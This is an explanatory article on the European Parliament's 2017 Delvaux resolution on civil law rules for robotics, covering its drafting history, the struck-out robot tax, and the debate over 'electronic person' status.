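# The Delvaux report: the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robots, electronic persons and robot taxes

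## From draft report to resolution, 2015 to February 2017

The Delvaux report is a text on robots and artificial intelligence (AI) that the European Parliament, the elected assembly of the European Union, adopted on 16 February 2017. It is named after Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the Socialists and Democrats group, who drafted it. The final version, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), calls on the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose civil law rules for robots, above all on who pays when a robot causes damage. The text became famous for the ideas of a legal status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots and a tax on robots. The final version kept the legal status as one option for the Commission to study, but members removed the tax before the final vote.

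The resolution is a request and has no legal force. In the EU the Commission proposes legislation, and Parliament can only amend proposals and vote on them, though Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it ask for a proposal. The Commission may refuse but must give its reasons, as EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) explained on the day of the vote.

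A request of this kind starts in one of Parliament's committees, in this case the Committee on Legal Affairs. The committee picks a rapporteur, the member who drafts the text and steers it through committee and then through the plenary, the sitting of the whole Parliament. Delvaux was the rapporteur, and five other political groups each appointed a "shadow" to follow the work on their behalf. The reasons for the resolution are in lettered clauses called recitals, which begin with "whereas", and its requests are in numbered paragraphs. All the forecasts about machine intelligence are in the recitals, so none of them is a request to the Commission.

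The text exists in three versions, and a quotation from one often does not match the others. *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (Delvaux, 2016) is Delvaux's own first text, dated 31 May 2016. *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017) is the committee report, the amended text that the Legal Affairs Committee adopted on 12 January 2017 and tabled on 27 January. The resolution is the plenary's version, adopted three weeks later. Across the three versions, the text grew from 38 numbered paragraphs to 68.

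The same few legal terms appear in all of them. Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. Humans have it, and the law also gives it to bodies such as companies, which can therefore own buildings or owe money. Strict liability is a duty to pay compensation regardless of fault. The victim has to prove the damage and its cause, but not that anyone was careless. Product liability is a producer's duty to pay for damage caused by a defective product. In 2017 the EU's product liability rules were based on a 1985 directive, which required the victim to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.

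This scheme is harder to apply to robots that learn. Suppose a care robot leaves the factory without defects, learns a new behaviour over months in someone's home, and injures a visitor. The victim may be unable to show a manufacturing defect or identify anyone who could have foreseen the injury. Delvaux argued that this gap called for new rules. Her draft report proposed strict liability as the general rule for damage by smart robots, but the resolution leaves the Commission to evaluate whether strict liability or another approach fits better.

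### The working group and the foresight study

The work began on 20 January 2015, when the Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on legal questions in robotics and AI. Its main task was to draft civil law rules. The group also included members of the industry, internal market and employment committees, and heard outside experts for more than a year before Delvaux published her draft.

Parliament also has its own Science and Technology Options Assessment panel (STOA), which supplies members with studies. The panel's Scientific Foresight Unit managed one called *Ethical Aspects of Cyber-Physical Systems*, dated May 2016. Cyber-physical systems are machines, such as robots and self-driving cars, in which networked software senses and acts on the physical world. The study's influence is clearest in the charter of ethics at the end of the resolution, since, according to one recital, the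 foresight unit helped draw it up. The Internal Market Committee's opinion on the draft also used the study's figure of €1.25 trillion for the value that the digital transformation of European manufacturing could add in 2025.

The resolution was the first version of the text to include the recital about the foresight unit and to list the study among the documents behind it. Neither reference appears in the draft report of May 2016 or the committee report, although the draft already contained the charter. In the plenary debate of 15 February 2017, Delvaux thanked her colleagues and "above all" the STOA team for their company on what she called a tremendous adventure (European Parliament, 2017). The study's influence on her forecasts is harder to judge, because the recitals that contain them cite no source.

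### The forecasts in three versions

All three versions open with the same sentence, an unusual one for a legal document. It says that people have long fantasised about building intelligent machines, and mentions Frankenstein's monster, the myth of Pygmalion (the sculptor whose statue came to life), the Golem of Prague and Karel Čapek, the Czech writer whom it credits with the word "robot". The next recital describes humankind as on the threshold of a new industrial revolution.

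After this shared beginning the versions part ways.

| Passage | Draft report, May 2016 | Committee report, January 2017 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When AI could surpass human intellect | "within the space of a few decades" | "in the long-term" | "in the long-term" |
| What could follow if people do not prepare | Loss of human control over AI, and perhaps of the capacity "to ensure the survival of the species" | Nothing | Nothing |
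| The economy in the longer term | "potential for virtually unbounded prosperity" | Nothing on unbounded prosperity | Nothing on unbounded prosperity |
| Qualification on Asimov's laws | "until such time, if ever, that robots become or are made self-aware" | "including robots assigned with built-in autonomy and self-learning" | As in the committee report |

The committee softened the text before it reached the plenary, removing the dates and the references to danger and boundless wealth. The plenary left the softened passages unchanged. Members had plenty of opportunity to rewrite the text. Parltrack, a website that compiles Parliament's procedural data, lists 926 amendments under the file, including amendments to the opinions of other committees.

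Besides removing text from the draft, the committee added assurances about innovation to three recitals that had none. The second recital had urged the legislature to consider "all" the implications of the new industrial revolution. The committee narrowed this to legal and ethical implications and added "without stifling innovation". It added similar assurances to a recital on the EU's cautious, step-by-step method and to the recital on the need for rules.

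The committee deleted Delvaux's warning that humanity might lose control of its own creation, but in the same revision it added a paragraph calling it essential to guarantee "that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". It also asked for research into the long-term risks and opportunities of AI, whereas Delvaux had asked for research programmes with short-term checks on their results.

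Neither the draft report nor the resolution uses the word "singularity", the usual name for a point at which machine intelligence grows beyond human prediction or control. The draft recital on the survival of the species comes close to the idea, but the sentence that replaced it does not, because it states only a possibility and gives no date or consequences.

The recital on Asimov's laws changed more subtly. Isaac Asimov's science-fiction stories of the 1940s gave robots three rules: do not harm humans, obey them, and protect yourself so long as this does not conflict with the first two. A later "zeroth" law puts humanity as a whole first. A footnote quotes all four laws, and the committee corrected the story title it gives from "Runabout" in the draft to "Runaround". Every version of the recital treats the laws as addressed to the people who design, produce and operate robots, on the ground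 that nobody can convert them into machine code.

Delvaux had placed this duty on humans only until robots become self-aware, if they ever do. That left open the possibility that a self-aware robot could itself be bound by rules, much as a person is. The committee removed the reference to self-awareness, and its wording keeps the duty on the humans behind a robot even if the robot is autonomous and able to learn.

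The new phrase probably came from the Civil Liberties Committee, whose November 2016 opinion uses nearly the same wording, including "built-in autonomy" and "self-learning". But that committee wanted rules closer to Asimov's. It asked for "robust conceptual laws or principles" for robots, including that a robot may not kill or harm a human being and must obey humans. The Legal Affairs Committee adopted the wording but still directed the laws at people rather than robots.

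### What Parliament asked for

The resolution's central request is for a directive, a law that each member state must write into its national law. Parliament wanted it to cover legal questions about robotics and AI "foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years", along with guidelines and codes of conduct. Delvaux had also asked the Commission to update the law once robots became more autonomous than anyone could reasonably predict in 2016, but the resolution omits this request.

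Any such law needs a definition of its subject. The European Parliament asked the Commission to define "smart autonomous robots" by these characteristics:

- The robot gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its environment, and it analyses those data.
- It learns from experience and interaction (an optional criterion).
- It has "at least a minor physical support", that is, a body of some kind.
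- It adapts its behaviour to its environment.
- It is not alive in the biological sense.

The draft contained the first four in slightly different words, and the committee added the last. The requirement of a body matters most because it excludes any program that trades shares or answers questions from a data centre, however capable, although other parts of the resolution deal with such software. One recital, for instance, concerns machines that choose their contracting partners and negotiate terms, which does not require a body. The definition is also inconsistent about learning, which the main text calls optional but the annex lists without that label.

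Parliament wanted an EU-wide register of advanced robots so that people could trace a robot to those responsible for it. The register would cover only categories where registration is "relevant and necessary", and the Commission would set the criteria. A new European agency for robotics and AI might run the register and advise public authorities on technical, ethical and regulatory questions. Delvaux's draft report had called for the agency to be created, with a proper budget and staff, but also said that its proposals would have no financial implications. The resolution asks the Commission only to consider an agency, and acknowledges that one would cost money.

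The resolution demands more transparency than the draft, which had dealt with it mostly in the charter, where designers should make a robot's decisions traceable. The resolution adds the principle that it should always be possible to give the rationale for any AI-assisted decision that substantially affects someone's life. Advanced robots should carry a "black box" that records every transaction and the logic that contributed to the machine's decisions. Members also held that it must always be possible to reduce an AI system's computations to a form people can understand, but they gave no test for when an explanation is good enough.

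The charter barely changed from draft to resolution. It contains a code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for the committees that review research ethics, and two model "licences", one for designers and one for users. The engineers' code is voluntary, and the licences are closer to lists of duties and permissions than to permits issued by an authority. Designers should build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)", make sure that people can recognise a robot as a robot, and obtain a favourable opinion from an ethics committee before testing one in a real environment. The code also recommends reversibility, meaning that a robot should have a model of which of its actions it can undo, so that a user can return it to a safe state. Users may not collect personal information without consent or turn a robot into a weapon. The resolution is remembered for electronic persons, but from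 the first draft the code included an instruction to consider "humans, not robots, as the responsible agents".

Much of the rest concerns particular machines. Parliament judged that the car industry needed common rules most urgently. It also said that a human surgeon should always make the initial plan for an operation and the final decision to carry it out. Members suggested that manufacturers of robotic prostheses and other advanced medical devices that people depend on deposit full design instructions, including source code, with independent bodies, so that someone could still repair a device after its maker stopped supporting it. They compared this to the copies that publishers deposit with a national library. The resolution also asks the Commission to monitor job trends and gives a long list of options on insurance, compensation funds and electronic persons.

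### The votes

The Legal Affairs Committee adopted the text on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Sources differ on the result of the plenary vote of 16 February. The summary in Parliament's Legislative Observatory, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. EU Reporter and others give 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions.

The second set of figures is right. The European Parliament's official minutes, published in Polish as *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), list every voter by name in the roll call on the whole resolution, with 396 for, 123 against and 85 abstaining. Five members later declared that they had meant to vote differently or had missed the vote, far too few to explain the gap between the two sets.

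Delvaux's Socialists and Democrats voted for the resolution with one exception, and most of the centre-right European People's Party and of the Greens joined them. The liberal group voted 43 to 10 against it, and its shadow rapporteur, Jean-Marie Cavada, was among those opposed. Most of the conservative ECR group abstained. Majorities on both the far right and the radical left voted against the resolution.

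The resolution passed by more than three to one, but Delvaux was unhappy with amendments that had removed text on work, tax and income. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income provided for in robotics* (2017) quoted a tweet she posted after the vote, in which she blamed "the coalition of the right, which refuses an open debate".

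## Robot taxes and basic income: proposed, struck out and revived

The adopted resolution contains no robot tax, does not ask the Commission to propose or study one, and never mentions basic income. People who say the European Parliament backed a robot tax in 2017 are usually thinking of the committee report, which was public for weeks before the plenary vote. That report said only that the idea "should be examined".

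Nor did the draft report of May 2016 propose a tax. Delvaux was worried about the tax base. European welfare states raise much of their money from wages, and one of her recitals warned that social security might not stay viable "if the current basis of taxation is maintained" while robots took over much human work. A government that wanted to change that basis would first need to know how much robots contribute. The annex would therefore have obliged firms to disclose:

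- how many smart robots they use
- how much they save in social security contributions by using robots instead of staff
- how much of their revenue, in amount and proportion, comes from robotics and AI.

The draft was inconsistent about how firm this demand was. Its annex imposed a reporting duty, while paragraph 23 called only for considering the "possible need" for such reporting, "for the purpose of taxation and social security contributions". The same paragraph said a general basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, should be "seriously considered", and invited all member states to do so.

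Only the first of the three figures would have been easy to produce. If forty people and twenty robots pack parcels together in a warehouse, and no parcel leaves without both, any division of the revenue between them is arbitrary. To calculate its savings, a firm would have to guess how many people it would otherwise have employed, and a company that had used robots from its first day would have no earlier payroll to compare. The robot count and the revenue figure also covered different technologies, because Delvaux's definition of a smart robot required a physical body while the revenue figure included all AI. A firm that replaced its call centre with software could therefore have reported no robots and a large share of revenue from AI.

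### How the tax got into the text

The Employment Committee took up the disclosure idea in its opinion, adopted in November 2016 by 36 votes to 7, with 9 abstentions. The committee wanted the Commission and member states to explore a system in which firms would give notice before installing robots and report the robots' share of turnover, again for tax and social security purposes.

Parltrack lists the amendments without their authors' names. One, evidently meant for the Employment Committee's opinion, proposed financing social protection through "a tax on robots or on automation which replaces human manpower" and giving further thought to an unconditional basic salary. The committee kept the general phrase about "new financing options" but left out the tax and the basic salary. It also did not adopt a proposal to help employees co-own the robots that might compete with them, which would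 have given them a second income without a new tax.

Parltrack lists three Legal Affairs Committee amendments to paragraph 23 with no replacement text, so they were probably proposals to delete it. Another amendment added a paragraph about "foreseeing changes to society" and proposed new models of work that could include a minimum citizens' income. Paragraph 44 of the committee report opens with nearly the same words, so the committee probably built on that amendment.

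The committee dropped Delvaux's disclosure duty and reduced basic income to one possible topic in "an inclusive debate" on employment models and the sustainability of tax and social systems. But in recital K of the committee report that Delvaux tabled in January 2017, it added a stronger proposal to her earlier warning about social security. It said that a tax on the work a robot performs, or a fee for using and maintaining one, should be examined as a way to fund support and retraining for workers whose jobs robots had reduced or eliminated.

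Even if the plenary had kept this recital, it would have had little legal effect, because Parliament does not use recitals to make requests. The directive that Parliament wanted was also unsuitable for a tax, because its proposed legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, expressly excludes fiscal provisions. EU tax legislation generally needs the unanimous agreement of the member states, so any one of them could have blocked a robot tax.

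The committee report was also inconsistent about automation's effect on jobs. It predicted in recital K that robots might take over much human work "without fully replenishing the lost jobs". Yet it also attributed 200 years of rising employment to technology (recital E) and stated that jobs grow faster in occupations that use computers more (recital J). According to recital J, automation could also bring production back to the EU, which a tax on robots would have made less likely.

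### How the plenary took it out

The plenary kept the optimistic recitals but removed the pessimistic one, recital K. It also kept the first half of paragraph 44, in which the European Parliament asks the Commission to analyse scenarios for the viability of national social security systems, but removed the second half, which concerned the debate on basic income. Parltrack lists separate roll-call votes on recital K and on each half of paragraph 44, which suggests that members voted down the unwanted passages one by one.

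When members rejected the whole of recital K, they removed both the tax and the warning, present since Delvaux's first draft, that robots might take over a large part of human work and undermine the funding of social security. The resolution still has a recital K, but it is the committee's former recital L, which concerns the concentration of wealth in the hands of a minority.

The resolution did keep one possible charge on robots, as an option for compensating accident victims. It mentions payments into a fund, made either once when a robot goes on the market or periodically during its lifetime. This money would pay for damage rather than replace lost payroll taxes. An amendment proposed in committee would have required every private company investing in robotics to pay a fixed annual percentage into the fund, but the committee did not adopt it.

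In a tweet after the vote, Delvaux blamed a coalition of the right. In a statement that Parliament published with the result, she identified the groups as the liberal ALDE, the centre-right European People's Party and the conservative ECR. She said she was pleased that her report had passed, but disappointed that these groups had refused to take account of possible harm to the job market. Parliament had refused to call for a debate that might include basic income, though Agence Europe's headline said it had rejected basic income itself.

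The International Federation of Robotics, which represents the industry worldwide, welcomed the decision. According to Reuters, the federation believed a robot tax would have damaged competitiveness and employment, because robots raise productivity and so create jobs. That argument addresses the total number of jobs, but does less to address recital K's other concern, people who lose their jobs and need money and training to find new ones.

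### Why taxes can tip a firm towards machines

The economic case for a robot tax starts from the fact that employers pay payroll taxes on workers but not on machines. Suppose a worker earns €40,000 a year and the employer pays another 25 percent in payroll taxes, for a total of €50,000. A machine that does the same work costs €46,000 a year.

| | Worker | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost before payroll tax | €40,000 | €46,000 |
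| Payroll tax | €10,000 | €0 |
| Annual cost to the firm | €50,000 | €46,000 |

Before tax the worker is €6,000 cheaper. After tax the machine is €4,000 cheaper, and the firm automates.

Whether this is a loss for society depends on what the worker does next. If the worker never finds another job, public funds lose €10,000 a year in contributions and may have to pay benefits as well. If the worker soon finds a job at the same wage, the contributions continue and the new employer presumably gets at least €50,000 worth of work a year, so the €46,000 machine was a good purchase for the economy too. The argument therefore depends heavily on recital K's claim that new jobs would not fully replace the old ones.

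A levy of more than €4,000 a year on the machine would reverse the firm's decision. So would cutting the payroll tax below 15 percent, since a €40,000 wage plus 15 percent is €46,000. The tax cut avoids having to define a robot, but the government has to find the missing revenue elsewhere.

The example somewhat exaggerates the gap, because a machine's price includes payroll taxes on the people who built it and its owner pays tax on profits. Still, *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, puts the effective US tax rate at over 25 percent on labour and about 5 percent on equipment and software. The second rate is low largely because firms can write off such investments quickly.

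The hardest practical problem is deciding what to tax. A tax limited to machines with bodies, as in the resolution's definition of a smart robot, would give firms a reason to automate with software instead. A tax on all labour-saving technology would have to include spreadsheets and ticket machines. Either tax would make investment more expensive, including investment that helps workers produce and earn more. If only one country or bloc introduced the tax, manufacturers could install their robots elsewhere and export the goods back.

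### What the optimal-tax models find

Economists had a strong reason to be sceptical of robot taxes. In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that a government with enough other taxes available should not tax the inputs that firms use in production, because doing so leaves less output to share. Robots are such an input. Later models therefore limit the government's other taxes, usually by assuming that it cannot set a separate income tax for people in routine jobs, the ones robots replace. A robot tax can then help these workers indirectly by slowing automation, which holds up their wages.

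Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles studied robot taxes in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, first circulated in 2017. In their model, robots replace routine workers, and people choose their skills when young. Cheaper robots then cause a very large rise in inequality under the existing US tax system. The published version finds that a government should tax robots while older routine workers, who can no longer change occupation, remain in the labour force. Once they have retired, the best robot tax is zero, because younger people have chosen their skills knowing that robots exist.

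In the first version of their paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles also considered adding a lump-sum payment, which works much like a basic income, to the existing tax system. With this payment, taxing robots was worthwhile only while automation was partial. Once robots did all the routine work, nobody earned wages from it, so a tax could no longer raise those wages.

Uwe Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots* models robots as replacing routine workers and making non-routine workers more productive. The best policy could in principle be a tax or a subsidy, depending on how robots affect wages at different points in the income distribution. Using US data, he finds that the optimal tax is positive but raises welfare only slightly, and that both the tax and the welfare gain become negligible as robots get cheaper. This is a problem for the political argument for a robot tax, which people make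 more forcefully as robots spread.

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning make fewer assumptions about how the economy works. They derive a formula for the best tax that relies on measured effects of robots on wages. Using evidence from the United States, they estimate that the best tax is between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value, or €1,000 to €3,700 on a robot worth €100,000. They too find that the best tax may fall as automation advances, even if inequality rises.

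These results support a small tax, in some cases a temporary one, mainly because in the models it changes wages. In Recital K, the committee wanted revenue for retraining, but a tax at such low rates would raise little money. The estimates are based on industrial robots and routine work, so they are a weak guide to AI that can do a large share of office and research work.

### Gates and the proposals that followed

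The day after the plenary vote, the news site Quartz published an interview in which Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates called for a robot tax. He argued that if a robot replaces a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work and pays income and social security taxes on it, the government should tax the robot at a similar level. He wanted to spend the money on jobs that still need people, such as caring for the elderly and teaching children, and he was willing to slow automation somewhat. His rate would be far higher than any in Costinot and Werning's models.

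Gates based his argument on the American payroll, and it did not depend on the Parliament's text. People nevertheless remember the two together because of their timing. Gates called outright for a tax, whereas recital K did not contain such a call. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, objected within weeks that there was no good reason to single out robots when check-in kiosks, word processors and mobile banking also save labour.

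Governments have mostly preferred to reduce tax breaks. In August 2017 South Korea announced that it would cut its tax deduction for investment in automation by up to two percentage points. Newspapers called this the world's first robot tax, although it only reduced a subsidy. In *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI* (2024), International Monetary Fund staff advised against special taxes on AI because these would be hard to design and could slow productivity growth. They suggested reviewing tax incentives that encourage firms to replace workers.

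Generative AI revived the more direct proposals, which now mainly targeted software. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested a "token tax", named after the small units of text that language models process. Governments might take, for example, 3 percent of what AI companies earn when customers use their models. This avoids having to define a robot, because the companies already meter and bill for use. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders's staff on the US Senate's labour committee published a report calling for a robot tax on large corporations. They warned that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, but the figure is weak evidence because they produced it with the help of ChatGPT.

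Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood assess such ideas in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026). They expect AI to erode revenue from taxes on wages first, and argue that consumption taxes could then provide more of the revenue. In their analysis, taxing AI systems themselves becomes important only later, when those systems produce most economic value and absorb a growing share of resources. Delvaux had identified the same weakness in the tax base ten years earlier, but her draft had no theory of what should replace it.

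None of these later proposals depends on the Delvaux report for its argument or design. The closest to Delvaux's original idea is a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, which seems to have arisen independently. It would require large companies to tell the Department of Labor how many jobs they had cut, created or left unfilled because of AI. Counting jobs is easier than dividing revenue between people and machines, as Delvaux's annex would have required.

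## The dispute over electronic persons, 2016 to 2018

Delvaux proposed electronic personhood as one way to deal with harm caused by robots that learn. Victims may be unable to find a defect in the robot or anyone who could have foreseen the harm. In recital AF of the resolution, the European Parliament concluded that the traditional rules "will not suffice" for robots that make autonomous decisions, because those rules would not establish who has to pay.

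That conclusion is too strong. Under Recital AD, two clauses earlier, manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does, whether or not anyone had foreseen the accident. Recital AH describes the 1985 product liability directive as covering only manufacturing defects, but a product was defective under the directive if it lacked the safety people were entitled to expect, for example because of bad design or missing warnings. The real difficulty was that a producer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. That defence would suit a producer whose robot picked up a dangerous habit six months later. Lawmakers could have closed this gap by changing which humans carry the risk.

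### The six options

In paragraph 59, Parliament listed possible solutions and asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" their implications when it assessed the impact of a future law:

- (a) compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot, which producers or owners would buy, as they do for cars
- (b) a compensation fund that does more than pay for uninsured damage
- (c) limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who pay into a fund or jointly take out insurance
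- (d) a choice between one general fund and a separate fund for each category of robot, and between a single contribution and regular ones
- (e) an entry in the EU register linking each robot to its fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot could look up the contributors and any limit on liability for property damage
- (f) in the long run, the status of electronic person for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would themselves be responsible for making good the damage they cause.

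The Commission could have combined several of these options. Only the last makes the robot itself responsible. Paragraph 56 states that, at least for now, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". The annex, which outlines the requested directive, calls for compulsory insurance and a fund but does not mention electronic persons.

Delvaux's draft, which the European Parliament published in May 2016, went further. It would have given electronic persons "specific rights and obligations", including the obligation to pay for damage. She did not list the rights, but another passage gives a hint of what she had in mind. A robot's fund could have received investments, donations and payments for the robot's services, much like a bank account in the robot's name. Members later deleted that half of the sentence, so option (b) still has a "not only" without a "but also". They also removed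 the reference to rights and added "in the long run" to option (f).

Parliament also changed how responsibility would be divided, which mattered more to manufacturers. Delvaux had proposed that the more autonomous a robot was, the less responsibility other parties should bear. This would have rewarded companies for building less controllable machines. In the resolution, the trainer's responsibility increases with the robot's autonomy and the length of its training. Parliament did not explain who the trainer is when a robot learns by itself in a customer's home.

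### What two victims would recover

Suppose a delivery robot crashes into a shop, causes €30,000 of damage to the building and its stock, and injures a passer-by whose losses come to €200,000. The robot's fund holds €20,000 and no insurance covers the accident. The victims can prove the robot caused the harm, and any humans or companies the law holds liable can afford to pay.

| Who is liable | Shop owner recovers | Passer-by recovers |
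|---|---|---|
| Humans or companies, without a cap | €30,000 | €200,000 |
| Contributors with limited liability, draft report | At most €20,000 | €200,000 |
| Contributors with limited liability, resolution | €20,000 if the fund sets the cap | €200,000 if paragraph 52 protects the claim |
| The robot alone, as an electronic person | About €2,600 | About €17,400 |

The second row follows from Delvaux's version of option (c), which capped property claims at the value of the fund and left other claims uncapped. The resolution has no such formula. Its option (e) still mentions limits on liability for property damage, but the text does not set them. In the last row, the two victims share the €20,000 in proportion to their losses.

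Paragraph 52 protects the passer-by but not the shop owner, because it covers only harm other than property damage. For such harm, it rules out any restriction on the type or extent of damages "on the sole grounds that damage is caused by a non-human agent". Even for the passer-by, it protects the size of the claim but not the debtor's ability to pay. An electronic person could owe her the full €200,000 and pay less than a tenth of it without breaching paragraph 52. A manufacturer might also argue that its liability was limited because it had paid into a fund, not on the "sole grounds" that a robot did the damage.

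Parliament did not settle the most important question about the last row, which is whether the producer or owner would still owe the missing €210,000. If they would, both victims recover everything, and the electronic person changes little except whom they sue first. Otherwise, the victims bear that loss. Parliament also set no minimum for the fund and did not say who would appear in court for the robot. Compulsory insurance for at least €230,000 would pay both victims in full under any of these rules.

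### The early critics

Some of the first detailed criticism came from a study that the Legal Affairs Committee itself received in 2016. In it, Nathalie Nevejans, who taught law at the University of Artois in France, supported much of Delvaux's draft, including the protection for personal injury claims, but rejected the electronic person. She argued that a company can act in law only because human beings act on its behalf. If a human also acts on behalf of the robot, the law could reach the same result more directly without the new status. If no human does, lawmakers would be treating a machine without a will of its own as a legal actor. She thought insurance, perhaps with a compensation fund, would serve victims far better.

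Nevejans also tried to show that the existing categories could handle most accidents. Designers and producers would be liable for faulty algorithms, and users or owners for harm that arose during use or learning. If several customers had used a robot and nobody could tell who had taught it what, the firm that hired it out would be liable. She conceded that causes would be harder to establish for self-learning machines. But under a special regime for "smart" robots, courts might need an expert in every case just to decide whether the robot was smart enough to qualify.

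She had also objected to the phrase "robots' liability", because it implied that a robot could be liable. The wording in paragraph 52 of the resolution became "civil liability for damage caused by robots", although "liability of robots" remains in the annex. Members seem to have taken some of her advice, but they kept the option she most wanted them to drop.

In 2017 the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made a more pragmatic case against electronic persons. They accepted that a legislature can make almost anything a legal person. They described legal personality as a useful fiction and a bundle of separate rights and duties, which the law can grant in whatever combination suits its purposes. But they objected that electronic personhood would be easy to abuse. People could assign a risky activity to a robot to avoid liability themselves,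 leaving victims with a claim against something that had no money.

Their main precedent was the International Tin Council, which a group of states had set up to control the tin market. When the price of tin collapsed, the Council could not pay its debts, and the English courts found no rule that would make the member states pay instead. Courts can hold a company's owners liable but rarely do, and an autonomous robot might have nobody behind it giving instructions. The law could require a robot's makers to give it starting capital, but once that ran out, a court could not threaten the robot with prison or expect a meaningful apology from it. The three authors allowed that very careful planning might solve these problems, but they saw no moral need to take the risk.

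The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, opposed legal status for robots on 31 May 2017. Robohub's *Livestream* (2017) had announced that morning that members would express conflicting views on the subject, but the whole opinion passed by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions, according to the Polish text in the Official Journal, *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017). In the press release *Artificial Intelligence*, the rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, called for an approach in which "machines remain machines".

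The Committee objected on grounds of moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else bears the cost of their mistakes. Liability gives a manufacturer a reason to prevent accidents, and this reason weakens if the robot owes the damages instead. In the delivery example, a manufacturer that has already put €20,000 into the fund pays nothing more whether the passer-by breaks a wrist or never walks again. Safety regulation and concern for its reputation would still restrain it.

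Two other bodies objected in replies to EU consultations. COMECE, which represents the Catholic bishops' conferences of the EU, said that paragraph 59(f) contradicted the concept of responsibility. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, said that robots should not have legal personality for at least the next 10 to 15 years, the period Parliament wanted its directive to cover. The Bar Council thought that existing principles of transport and insurance law were a sufficient basis for new rules.

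### The open letter of April 2018

By early 2018 the Commission was drafting its first AI strategy, and Nevejans feared it would include legal personality for robots. She wrote an open letter to the Commission and began collecting signatures. Her appeal to colleagues, *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* (2018), described the resolution as "proposing the adoption of the legal personality of robots". She quoted paragraph 59(f) below her signature but left out the opening words of paragraph 59, in which Parliament asked only that the Commission explore the options.

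The letter was dated 5 April 2018, according to TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018). It had 156 signatories from 14 European countries when Janosch Delcker reported on it for Politico on 11 April, in *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’* (2018). They included computer scientists, law professors and company heads. The letter had 162 signatories by 13 April and 257 by 8 June. The June figure comes from RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), whose author signed after attending a seminar on the subject in Utrecht.

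The signatories said they wanted European rules for robotics, but they objected to the electronic person. *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) quotes their description of it as "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". On technical grounds, they argued that the proposal wrongly assumed nobody could prove liability for damage by a self-learning robot. They thought Parliament had overestimated even the most advanced robots, misunderstood what unpredictability and self-learning meant in practice, and let science fiction and sensational press reports influence its view. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who signed, gave Delcker the example of Sophia, a humanoid show robot that had received Saudi citizenship and appeared at the United Nations. He worried that lawmakers would take such performances at face value.

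The legal objection went through three possible models for a robot's status. UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* reproduces the full argument:

- **A natural person.** The robot would then have human rights, such as dignity, pay and citizenship, in conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights.
- **A legal person, such as a company.** This model requires human beings behind the entity to represent and direct it, and a robot has none.
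- **A trust**, an arrangement in which a trustee manages property for someone else's benefit. Trusts are complex and would not settle who is liable, and a human trustee would still be responsible in the last resort.

### Delvaux's reply

Delvaux answered on 13 April. According to Hansens (2018), in *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, she complained that the experts had read only part of her text. This surprised her all the more because some of them had apparently contributed to the work behind it. She said Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to study the consequences of a legal status. She herself preferred the risk management approach, which places liability on the person best able to prevent or limit the harm.

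Delvaux was right about the resolution, but her account of her own preference fits the record less well. The 2016 draft made strict liability the general rule, and risk management appears only in the later text. She had also spoken warmly of electronic personality. In an interview that Future Timeline (2017) carried, she suggested a limited version "at least where compensation is concerned", though she added that it was "not for tomorrow". She told Weng, in *A European perspective on robot law*, that it "could be a possible way forward" for robots that learn. By April 2018 she was less sure. Delcker reported her saying that Parliament might decide it was a bad idea, and that her main aim had been to start a public debate.

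### How the objections hold up

The human rights objection is the weakest part of the letter, at least against the adopted text. Companies own property and appear in court without being able to vote or marry, and the law could give robots even fewer rights and duties. Supporters of electronic personality had this kind of limited status in mind. Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, told Delcker that robots should have a personality "like companies have", which would not make them conscious. The objection was stronger against the 2016 draft, which included unspecified rights for robots and payments to them.

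The other two legal objections are in tension. The signatories rejected the company model because a robot has no human behind it, and the trust model partly because that model would still require one. A legislature could require every electronic person to have a human representative, and Delvaux told Delcker that a robot would remain a machine with a human backing it. But Nevejans's 2016 argument would then apply again, since if the law can already identify a responsible human, it is unclear why the robot needs a status of its own.

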